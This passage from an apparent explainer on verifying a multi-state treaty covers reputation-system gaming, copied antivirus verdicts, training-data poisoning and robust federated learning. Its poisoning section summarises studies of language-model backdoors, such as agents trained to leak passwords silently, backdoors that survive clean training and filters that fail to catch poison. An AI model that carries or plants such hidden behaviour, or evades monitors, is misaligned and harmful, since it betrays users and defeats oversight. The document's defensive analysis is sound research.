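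They also closed a loophole that G could have used. A source could send a single accurate reading, earn a high rating, and then stay silent whenever an accurate reading would hurt it. So they multiply each source's rating by a factor that depends on how often it reports. A source that reports as often as the average keeps 76% of its rating, and one that reports a tenth as often keeps only 10%. This discourages strategic silence, but it also penalises a state whose meters really did fail in a storm.

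### How members game their scores

A patient member can *build up trust and then use it to pass off one decisive lie*. G might report honestly for years and falsify only the report for the quarter in which it trains a forbidden model. Discounting can't prevent this, because the score falls only after the lie, and then only from 0.92 to 0.83. Ganeriwal and Srivastava admit that a clever adversary could take over a highly reputed sensor and exploit its standing. They suggest having a few well-protected, trusted devices check on the others from time to time. In the treaty, inspectors could do this, but they would have to visit states with perfect records as often as the rest, and a check would still have to fall in the quarter that G falsifies.

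A less patient member can alternate between honesty and lies. With the discount of 0.9 and the threshold of 0.8, G can lie in every twelfth report indefinitely without falling below the threshold. The rule therefore never catches G, though it shuts out honest C after two faulty reports in a row. The states could count a false report more heavily than a correct one, or let old false reports lose weight more slowly. Either change would force G to lie less often, but would also keep C out for longer after its next fault.

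Members who share their opinions of one another can also defame an honest member. If E, F and G each add ten invented complaints to C's 98 good reports, C's score falls to 99 / 130, or 0.76, even without any discounting. The simplest defence is to let members pass on only good opinions, as Ganeriwal and Srivastava do. But then members can't warn each other, so each has to discover every cheat for itself.

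It also leaves members free to *praise accomplices*, so F can vouch for G every week. CONFIDANT blocks false praise by passing on only negative opinions, but this makes defamation possible again. OCEAN, a third system in Sen's survey, ignores other members' opinions, which makes it immune to both false praise and defamation. However, its scores take much longer to rise and fall, so a cheat stays in the network longer.

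Some designs accept an accusation only if enough sources support it. Sen describes one that requires four separate sources and treats an accuser who can't find them as the wrongdoer. This discourages honest warnings, and a sparse network may not have four witnesses. Among the seven states, four of the other six would need to have seen the same thing. If only D's satellite passed over at the right hour, D would do better not to report what it saw.

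A more promising defence is to score members separately as witnesses. Sen reports that a later version of CONFIDANT tracks how well each member's opinions have matched what others observed directly, and gives second-hand opinions little influence in any case. F can get around this by telling the truth about A to E, where it has nothing to gain from lying, and using the credibility it earns to lie about G.

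Finally, a member with a bad record can *re-enter under a new name*. In the beta system a newcomer scores 0.5, so G, which scores 0.37 after its ten lies, would do better to start again. Ganeriwal and Srivastava remove this incentive by giving newcomers no trust at first. Rezvani and colleagues similarly leave a new sensor's readings out of the estimate until there are enough to judge its accuracy. Honest newcomers then have no influence for a while, but that is acceptable. A state can't escape its record by changing its name, but a company inside G can close and reopen as a new one. As with the median, counting members by the state that controls them solves this unless G can hide who owns the new company.

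### How many liars a reputation system can withstand

None of these schemes has a proven limit like the ones for agreement or the median. The proofs concern honest mistakes. The beta formula is exact if each member's probability of reporting correctly never changes, and the inverse-square weights are optimal if everyone's errors are independent and normally distributed, but liars deliberately violate both assumptions.

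The case for using reputation systems against deliberate liars rests on assumptions and experiments. Ganeriwal and Srivastava's watchdogs generally need most of the neighbouring sensors to report truthfully, since they assess each sensor by comparing it with the rest. In *An Efficient Security Mechanism for High-Integrity Wireless Sensor Networks* (2010), Sen assumes that no sensor is compromised when the network starts up. A state that signs the treaty already intending to cheat would violate that assumption from the start. *Reputation-based framework for high integrity sensor networks* (2008) adds to simulation with tests on a small laboratory network and on data from sensors in a nature reserve, but faults in those outdoor sensors are a poor substitute for deliberate deception by a government.

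Rezvani and colleagues' eight colluders out of 23 come to about 35%, but that result is for one attack on artificial data. The field's history suggests caution, because the older filters had also done well against the attacks their designers tried, until Rezvani and colleagues thought of a new one. The median's limit of one half holds whatever the liars do, so it deserves much more confidence than a higher percentage from a simulation would.

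Weighting by reputation can lower the number of liars that a median withstands. If each state's report counts in proportion to its score, the dishonest states need half of the total weight, which they may reach with fewer than half of the members. Suppose three dishonest states, E, F and G, have behaved perfectly so far and score 0.92 each, while faults and false complaints have reduced the four honest states to 0.65 each. The dishonest states hold 2.76 of the total weight of 5.36, or 51%, and can set the weighted median wherever they like. With equal weights, they would need a fourth state.

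Reputation weights can also protect a shared system from a dishonest majority. If four states have already lost their credibility and score 0.1 each, three honest states scoring 0.9 each outweigh them by 2.7 to 0.4. But this works only if the cheats exposed themselves one at a time while honest members were still in control. Four states that planned together would all wait and cheat on the same day, before their scores had fallen.

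The sensor schemes also may not carry over because Ganeriwal and Srivastava don't defend against selfish members. A sensor network has a single owner, and no sensor gains by sparing itself at the expense of the rest, but the seven rival states, even the honest ones, have their own interests. They would be safer giving every state equal weight in the estimate and using the scores to decide whom to inspect more often. A wrong score would then waste an inspector's time without changing the verdict. They would still need some surprise visits to states with spotless records, because otherwise G could avoid inspection by keeping its record clean.

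### VirusTotal and the borrowed verdict

Antivirus companies have run something close to a shared verification system for years. VirusTotal is a website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs and shares the results with the companies that make them. The companies are competitors, but each benefits from learning about malicious files it missed.

In 2010 the Russian firm Kaspersky tested whether its rivals were copying its work. It labelled ten harmless files as malicious and put them on VirusTotal. Within about ten days, up to 14 other firms had also flagged them. One or two firms might have made the same mistake independently, but it's hard to believe that 14 did so that quickly.

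Someone looking up one of those files could have seen 15 companies calling it dangerous, though all 15 verdicts may have come from one company's deliberate error. Copied verdicts are perfectly correlated, so 15 of them are worth no more as evidence than one. A reputation system would have made matters worse. Suppose 20 firms check a file, 15 flag it, and the system scores each firm by its agreement with the majority. Kaspersky and the 14 firms that copied it would gain, and the five that examined the file and correctly found nothing would lose. Kaspersky's rivals presumably copied it because of its good reputation.

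In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious charge from two former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tricked competitors into treating harmless files as malicious, partly to punish them for copying. By their account, engineers inserted bad code into common software and submitted the doctored files to VirusTotal anonymously, hoping that rivals' programs would also flag the clean originals. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had itself been a victim of similar attacks. The former employees remained anonymous, and no public evidence has settled the matter. Kaspersky's open experiment in 2010 shows that the trick could work, but it does not prove that the company later did the same in secret.

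Analysing satellite images is expensive, so a small state might be tempted to save money by endorsing whatever A concludes. If A were wrong or lying, its false conclusion would look like several independent findings. The seven states can prevent direct copying by having each submit a sealed verdict, with the images it relied on, before seeing any other. They could also borrow Kaspersky's method and occasionally plant a harmless false finding to see who repeats it. All seven would have to agree to this in advance, or the state that planted the finding would look dishonest.

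## Poisoned training data: when a small share is enough

If G understates its power draw this quarter, the false report affects only one result. The median limits the damage, and a genuine satellite image may contradict the figure. A false record in the training data is harder to contain because it changes how the model evaluates all later evidence. Once G's mislabelled "cold stores" have trained the model to ignore a certain chiller, it will misclassify even accurate photographs of G's secret building until someone retrains it.

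G could also fool an honestly trained model by painting its building to look like a cold store. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this kind of attack evasion, because it happens when the model is already in use. Painting hides one building, but poisoning happens during training and can hide every building of a chosen type.

### Three kinds of poisoning

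*General degradation* makes the model worse at everything. G could label thousands of its records at random, so that the model confuses data centres with warehouses everywhere. This would help G if the other members gave up on the model, but they would soon notice that something was wrong.

For this kind of poisoning, the share of bad data is a sensible measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted. The loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as *C* × shareᵃ, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Adding clean data lowers the share and so reduces the damage.

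A *targeted error* affects only one kind of case, as when G labels buildings with a certain chiller "cold store". Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect in language models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They added a small amount of text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to favour that company too.

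A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present in the input. G might submit pictures of data centres with a white square on the roof, all labelled "cold store". The model would still recognise data centres without the square, including those with the unusual chiller. G could decide years later which building to hide, and then paint the square on its roof. An inspector could discover a targeted error by accident when visiting an honest state's data centre that has the same chiller, but a backdoor would have no effect until G used the trigger.

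### The classical limit on false records

Michael Kearns and Ming Li worked out in 1993 how large a share of false records a learner can withstand. If the model's error must stay below a fraction *ε*, the share of false records must stay below

*ε* / (1 + *ε*)

For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. Collecting more data doesn't raise it.

Diochnos's version of the proof needs only two kinds of building. Suppose that 95% of buildings are ordinary and easy to classify, while 5% have the unusual chiller. One possible rule, the true one, is that buildings with this chiller are data centres. Another is that they are cold stores. The honest members supply 1,000 records, including 50 of buildings with the chiller, all labelled "data centre". G adds 50 records of such buildings labelled "cold store".

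The learner now has 50 records supporting each rule. If the second rule were true and G had lied in the other direction, the learner would have the same 1,050 records, so no method can tell which rule is right. A learner that picks the wrong one misjudges every building with the chiller, which is 5% of all buildings. G needed 50 false records out of 1,050, or 4.8%. In general, there are as many false records as honest records that contradict them when the false share *η* equals (1 − *η*)*ε*, and solving for *η* gives the formula.

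The proof assumes a liar who can invent whole records but can't alter anyone else's, which fits the treaty well. If G could only change labels, and only on records picked at random, it would spoil a few records of every kind and the honest labels would stay in the majority. Diochnos shows that learning is then possible even with almost half the records open to tampering. G can do much more harm with invented records because it can make them all describe one rare type of building.

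Two other assumptions are less realistic. The learner has to succeed whatever the mix of buildings, including the mix that suits the liar best. It also has no information about who supplied each record. In the example, the states could see that all 50 "cold store" labels came from G while the 50 "data centre" labels came from several members. They would then know where to send an inspector, though the pattern alone would not prove G wrong.

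According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Leslie Valiant suspected in 1985 that learning might tolerate only very low rates of such errors. Kearns and Li confirmed this and showed that a learner can tolerate a rate of roughly the same order as the limit.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) puts the lowest error achievable without random guessing at about *η* / (1 − *η*), where *η* is the falsified share of the data. If G falsified its entire seventh of the data, the seven states would have to accept an error of about 1/6, or 17%. A learner that may guess at random can halve this to about 8%, because its guesses on the disputed buildings would be right half the time.

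Both figures are too high for a treaty, and they are only averages over all buildings. If one building in a thousand is a hidden data centre, a model that misses all of them has an average error of 0.1%. To make the model miss them, G only has to supply more false records of that type than the other six members have supplied honest ones. If the others have supplied 20, G needs 21, whether the whole collection holds a thousand records or a million.

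### The 250-document experiment

With a backdoor, G has no honest records to outnumber, because no honest member has photographed a data centre with a white square on its roof. This suggests that the number of poisoned records should matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

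Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the smallest trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

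At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. The backdoor also tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the model had been trained on in between.

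The pattern was the same in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for this to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples were 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The success of a backdoor that made a Llama model comply with harmful requests also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. However, the number needed in a set of 1,000 ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how strongly each example changed the model.

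These backdoors were simple, and producing gibberish is easy to learn and does little harm. Anthropic, the AI company that helped run the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The backdoors were also fragile. After Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching model on 100 examples of the correct behaviour, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time.

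### Later experiments with harder behaviours

Several groups tried more complicated backdoors in 2026. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent to leak its user's passwords from a certain year onward without mentioning it. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the backdoor needed many more of them. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data was not a useful predictor, since the backdoor could fail even when almost half the data was poisoned.

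Clean data did have one effect, which was to help the attacker hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often leaked passwords without the trigger, and anybody testing it would have noticed. Of the 36 successful backdoors with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 almost never leaked passwords without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 with fewer clean examples.

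Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in a model's first training can survive the later, clean training that turns it into an agent. They poisoned 0.1% of the first training text, about half a million documents, so that the agent would run an attacker's command when it encountered a certain ordinary-looking phrase. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked on 92.7% of test requests in at least one of 32 attempts. With the same share of poisoned text, it worked on only 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

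With a rarer trigger phrase, cutting the full dose to 2,500 documents lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Since 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish, 250 is not a universal threshold. The result rests on a single training run, and an intermediate dose of about 50,000 documents had an even lower success rate, 0.8%. Hu and colleagues also kept the total amount of text fixed, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

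The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from larger models than from smaller ones. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies' behaviours and model sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, but the seven states shouldn't count on a bigger model to protect them.

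Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They used 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and each answered a request from a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users were added to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

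They attribute the effect to contrast. If every example has both the trigger and the odd origin, training doesn't push the model to connect the two. Clean examples of the same task provide the contrast, because only the odd examples contain the trigger. The effect also occurs outside language models. In a small image classifier, 500 digits with a white patch and a false label of 7 had little effect by themselves. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the classifier misread 60.5% of other patched digits as sevens, up from 9.8%. It hardly ever misread digits without the patch.

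### What a seventh of the data can do

Suppose each of the seven states supplies 10,000 labelled records and G poisons 300 of its own. Those 300 are 3% of G's records and 0.43% of the total, far below Kearns and Li's 4.8%. If 300 are enough for the backdoor, G supplies about thirty times as many records as it needs to poison.

Adding more honest members wouldn't help. With 100 states instead of seven, G's 300 records would be 0.03% of the total, and the backdoor could work just as well. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest it might even work better, because the honest members would supply the contrast. With a median, however, 99 honest members would leave G almost powerless.

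The states could try to limit how many records each member supplies. To keep G below 100, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, they would have to train the model on 700 records in all, which may be too few to learn much about data centres. Nobody has measured the safe number for a building classifier, which could be lower than 100 or much higher. Without some further defence, a model trained on everyone's pooled records isn't safe if even one member is dishonest.

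### Filtering and provenance

*Filtering* means removing suspicious records before training. It works best against poison that looks odd, but a careful poisoner makes it look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. The detectors flagged the most suspicious 2% of examples. Most set-ups caught no poison, although flagging 2% at random would have caught about two of the 100 poisoned examples.

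Even a good filter may not stop an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned records. If 250 are enough and G can submit 10,000, the filter has to catch more than 97.5% of them. G could also test its records on a copy of the filter first.

Ordinary data cleaning at least makes poisoning laborious on the open web. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would end up in a language model's training data. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. The combined success rate is about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 through. G does not face these odds because the treaty entitles it to submit records.

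G also has an advantage because the poisoned data can be ordinary except for its labels. Anthropic still considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The seven states can use this advantage by freezing the records at a deadline and checking them afterwards.

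*Provenance records* help with those checks. They list who supplied each training record, when, from which image, and who chose the label. They can't prove that a label is true, but inspectors can use them to find the building and check. A smaller share of false records does little to weaken a backdoor, but it makes the backdoor harder to find through random visits. If 300 of G's 10,000 records are false, visiting 100 buildings at random gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If G supplies 100,000 records and 300 are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors would need about 1,000 visits to get back to 95%.

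Provenance also lets the states retrain the model without G's records and see which verdicts change. If they instead trained a test model on G's records alone and looked for bad behaviour, they could miss the poisoning. Clarke and colleagues' students of the German-speaking model would have passed that test, since they behaved normally until the clean data was added.

### Testing against clean records

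The states could also keep a set of buildings that all seven have inspected together, and test the finished model on them. This would quickly show whether the model had become less accurate overall. It would expose a targeted error only if the set included enough buildings of the affected type and the states scored each type separately, since a rare type barely affects the overall score.

A model with a backdoor passes a general performance test unless the trigger happens to be in the test set. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Pallakonda and colleagues could not distinguish poisoned models from harmless ones by their scores on 18 benchmarks.

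Monitoring the agent's actions worked better. A monitor that checked each action before it ran caught every password leak, though all the leaks used the same command, and it wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. A monitor would have much less evidence to use with the building classifier, because stealing a password requires an action that can be intercepted, whereas a false "cold store" output looks the same as a true one.

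A clean set has uses beyond testing. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that use one to recognise a poisoned model, spot inputs that contain a trigger, or train the bad behaviour away. Souly and colleagues did the last of these with 100 corrective examples, but they knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training that wasn't aimed at it. The states couldn't aim their training at a particular behaviour, because they wouldn't know what G had planted or whether it had planted anything.

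### One model per member

The most dependable defence limits the effect of poisoned data instead of trying to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote. A false record can corrupt only the model that trains on it, so it changes at most one vote.

The seven states could train a separate model on each member's records and take the majority verdict. Suppose five models call a building a data centre and two call it a cold store. If one of the five changes its vote, the verdict stands at 4 to 3. If two change, it flips to 3 to 4. With seven models and two possible answers, the number of changed votes a verdict can withstand is half the gap between the votes, rounded down. That is one for a 5 to 2 result, two for 6 to 1, three for 7 to 0 and none for 4 to 3.

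The states can use this rule without knowing who lied. If they want to be safe against two dishonest members, they can accept verdicts of 6 to 1 or 7 to 0 and send inspectors when the vote is closer. Whether G supplies 300 false records or 10,000, and whether or not the records contain a backdoor, G corrupts only one model.

That protection depends on dividing the data by member. Levine and Feizi instead assign records to parts by a fixed formula that ignores who supplied them. This is reasonable against an outsider who can add only a few records, but it would spread G's 300 records across all seven parts, about 43 in each, and might let them corrupt every model.

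Voting lowers accuracy because each model learns from only part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured accuracy on three standard image datasets. The last column shows how many added or removed training images the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
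| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 44.5% | none, as accuracy is below half |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples, so splitting the data barely reduces accuracy. Telling data centres from warehouses is surely closer to the harder tasks. Seven parts should reduce accuracy less than fifty. But these experiments mixed the images, while each state in the treaty mostly has records of its own buildings, so models trained on honest data will disagree more often and the gaps between votes will shrink. The guarantee also covers only whether poison changed the verdict, not whether the verdict is right. If G is the only state that uses the unusual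 chiller, the other six models may have been trained without any examples of it, and they could all be wrong even if G supplies no false data.

The members can recover much of the lost accuracy if they can trust the images and doubt only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images what buildings generally look like, and only the labels are divided among the models. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, this raised accuracy on the photographs from 70.2% to 90.9% with 50 parts, and accuracy was still 89.0% with 1,000 parts. The seven states could do the same with images from a commercial satellite company that none of them controls. If G supplied some of the shared images, the guarantee would no longer hold.

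*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by letting each part of the data train several models. The tradeoff is doubtful when each part is one member's entire data. If every state's records went into two of the seven models, each model would learn from more data, but G could change two votes, so a 5 to 2 verdict would no longer be safe against one dishonest member.

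Separate training also helps only if the models don't share a starting point. To save money, all seven states might download the same free model and fine-tune it on their own records. SilentCall was an attack by a model's publisher, and Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from initial training can survive later training on clean data. If G or anyone else poisoned the downloaded model, all seven votes could change together, and a 7 to 0 verdict would offer no protection.

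## Federated learning: combining model updates when honest members differ

Separate models limit G to one vote but waste data. In federated learning, the seven states train a single model together without sharing their records, so G's contribution goes into the same model as everyone else's. The states' safety then depends on the rule that combines the contributions.

### One training round

A round starts when a coordinator sends the model's current parameters to every member. Each member runs the model on its own records, works out which small changes to the parameters would reduce the errors, and sends those changes back. This list of changes is the member's *update*. The coordinator merges the updates into one and applies it:

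new parameters = old parameters + step size × combined update

In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) ran 2,000 rounds of federated learning on an image classifier with 1.3 million parameters, so every update was a list of 1.3 million numbers. The coordinator is only a program, so each state can run its own copy, provided the combining rule uses no randomness.

Because the records never leave the member, the coordinator can't tell whether G's update comes from honest records, mislabelled ones or none at all. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) names this as the central security problem of federated learning. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers having participants recompute one another's updates, but everyone would then need the data and have to repeat all the work. Testing each update on jointly inspected buildings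 could still miss harm to the model's results for a rare type of building.

### Rules for combining updates

A plain average of updates is as vulnerable as an average of meter readings, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that giving members different weights doesn't help. The main alternatives work as follows:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
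- *Krum* picks the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. (Krum was a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.)
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- *Centred clipping* starts from a reference point, such as the last combined update. It pulls any update that lies beyond a set radius back to that radius, averages the results, and repeats from the new average.

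Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. In an example where seven states train a model with only two parameters and want protection against two liars, each score uses the 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours.

| State | Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
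| B | (2, 1) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| C | (2, 2) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| D | (2, 3) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| E | (3, 2) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| F (dishonest) | (−6, −6) | 1, 113, 113 | 227 |
| G (dishonest) | (−6, −7) | 1, 128, 130 | 259 |

Krum chooses C's update, (2, 2), which happens to equal the average of the five honest updates. F and G are close to each other, but each one's score must also include its distances to two honest states' updates, which are far away. If Krum counted the distances to all the other updates, two liars could manipulate its choice with the same decoy trick that worked against iterative filtering.

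The other rules give these results on the same seven updates:

| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.7, 1.7) |
| Krum | (2, 2) |
| Geometric median | (1.7, 1.7) |
| Centred clipping with a radius of 2 | (1.5, 1.4) |

The plain average would train the model in the wrong direction, while the other five methods point the right way. Centred clipping does worst of the five because F's and G's updates still count after clipping, each with a length equal to the radius. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that this bias grows with the share of liars and with the differences among honest members. They propose ignoring updates beyond the radius instead of shortening them. With a good starting point, that would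 give (2, 2) here.

*Multi-Krum* extends Krum by averaging several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest ones. *Bulyan* applies Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*f* updates, then takes their trimmed mean. This guards against an update that is close to the others overall but extreme in a single parameter.

### How many members each rule needs

Krum requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3, and Bulyan requires *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3. The table shows how many liars each rule can tolerate in groups of four, six and seven.

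| Rule | Condition | Four members | Six members | Seven members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median, centred clipping | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bulyan | *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the limit in the first row, the trimmed mean drops everything but the middle one or two values, so it becomes the median.

Krum's condition ensures that the neighbours counted in each update's score include at least one honest one. Suppose E joins F and G, making three liars among the seven members. Each score then counts 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 neighbours. If the three liars send identical updates, each has two neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, the lowest possible score, so Krum picks their update however absurd it is. The median would still give a value within the honest range for every parameter.

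Besides that condition, Krum's original proof requires the honest updates to be close together relative to the length of their average. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the formula. With seven members, two of them liars, the honest average must be more than 7.3 times as long as the typical distance between an honest update and that average. In the example above, it is only 3.2 times as long, so the theorem didn't guarantee Krum's correct answer, even though the honest states seem to agree rather well.

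### When honest members disagree

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), an early analysis of the median and trimmed mean, assumes that all members' data come from the same source. The seven states don't meet this assumption. One has desert data centres with dry coolers and another has converted paper mills, so honest training on their records produces different updates. This *heterogeneity* can make robust rules fail even when every member is honest.

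Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a simple example in which an odd number of members split as evenly as possible between sending +1 and −1. The average is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return whichever value the majority sent. They then trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest members, whose data differed and included far more of some digits than of others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, and centred clipping caused no loss of accuracy. Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%, because the models trained with these rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

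For a verification system this is an unpleasant way to fail, since the rare type of building is the one that matters.

There is a general reason why disagreement hurts. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, rate each rule by a *robustness coefficient* *κ*, which is the smallest number for which this always holds:

squared error of the combined update ≤ *κ* × spread of the honest updates

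The spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. No rule can have a *κ* below *f* / (*n* − 2*f*). With seven states, this minimum is 0.2 for one liar, 0.67 for two and 3 for three. In the worked example the spread is 0.8, so the lowest error that any rule could guarantee against two liars is √(0.67 × 0.8), or about 0.7. Doubling the spread would double the limit on the squared error.

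The rules in use have much weaker guarantees than this ideal. With one liar among seven, the formulas that Wang and colleagues list give a *κ* of 1.4 for the trimmed mean, 5.8 for the median and 7.2 for Krum, compared with the ideal of 0.2. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, have tightened the guarantee for Krum and given the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although people had long preferred it in practice.

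### A limit that falls as differences grow

If the spread had a fixed ceiling, liars could only add a fixed amount of error and the breakdown point would stay at one half. But honest updates often disagree more when the model is far from its goal. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore describe heterogeneity with two numbers, *G* and *B* (this *G* has nothing to do with the state):

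spread of the honest updates ≤ *G*² + *B*² × (length of the honest average)²

At the best shared model the honest average is zero, so *G* covers the disagreement that remains there. *B* covers the disagreement that grows with the distance still to go. They prove that no method can give a meaningful guarantee unless

*f* / *n* < 1 / (2 + *B*²)

*B* can be thought of as a measure of how few honest members have anything to contribute on some question. If half of the honest members send the same update and the other half send zero, the average is half the size of that update, and every member differs from the average by that same amount, so *B* is 1. If only one in five sends the update, *B* is 2. For any such split, the share of honest members who send the update is 1 / (1 + *B*²).

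Lying members can force a tie if there are at least as many of them as honest members with relevant data. Suppose that among the honest states only A and B have buildings with the unusual chiller. Their updates teach the model that such buildings are data centres, while C, D and E send nothing about them. F and G lie by sending equally strong updates in the opposite direction. The coordinator sees two states on each side and three abstentions, just as it would if F and G were honest and A and B were lying. To avoid this, *f* has to be smaller than (*n* − *f*) / (1 + *B*²), which rearranges to the limit above. Allouah and colleagues' proof makes the same argument more carefully.

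| *B* | Active share of honest members | Dishonest share must stay below | Liars among seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | one half | 3 |
| 1 | one half | one third | 2 |
| 2 | one fifth | one sixth | 1 |

Once *B*² reaches 5, seven states can't bear even one liar.

Error can grow sharply even when the number of liars is below the limit. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to *f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*). With *B* = 1 and seven states, this expression equals 1/4 for one liar and 2 for two, so the second liar makes the smallest guaranteed error eight times as large.

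Allouah and colleagues also tested this in practice. Ten honest members each held images of a single handwritten digit, making their data about as different as possible, and between one and nine liars sent reversed updates. Four robust rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, all failed once the liars made up more than a quarter of the group, which the old limit of one half could not explain.

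Practical rules may fail well before the theoretical limit. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, treat the combined update as the honest average plus an error, part of which is proportional to that average. Training is guaranteed to progress only if *κB*² is below 1, since otherwise the error can be as large as the honest average. With the ideal *κ* of 0.2, training can tolerate one liar among seven up to a *B*² of 5, as before. With the proven *κ* of 1.4 for the trimmed mean, the guarantee ends at a *B*² of about 0.7. A better proof might narrow that gap, so the trimmed mean may still work above 0.7.

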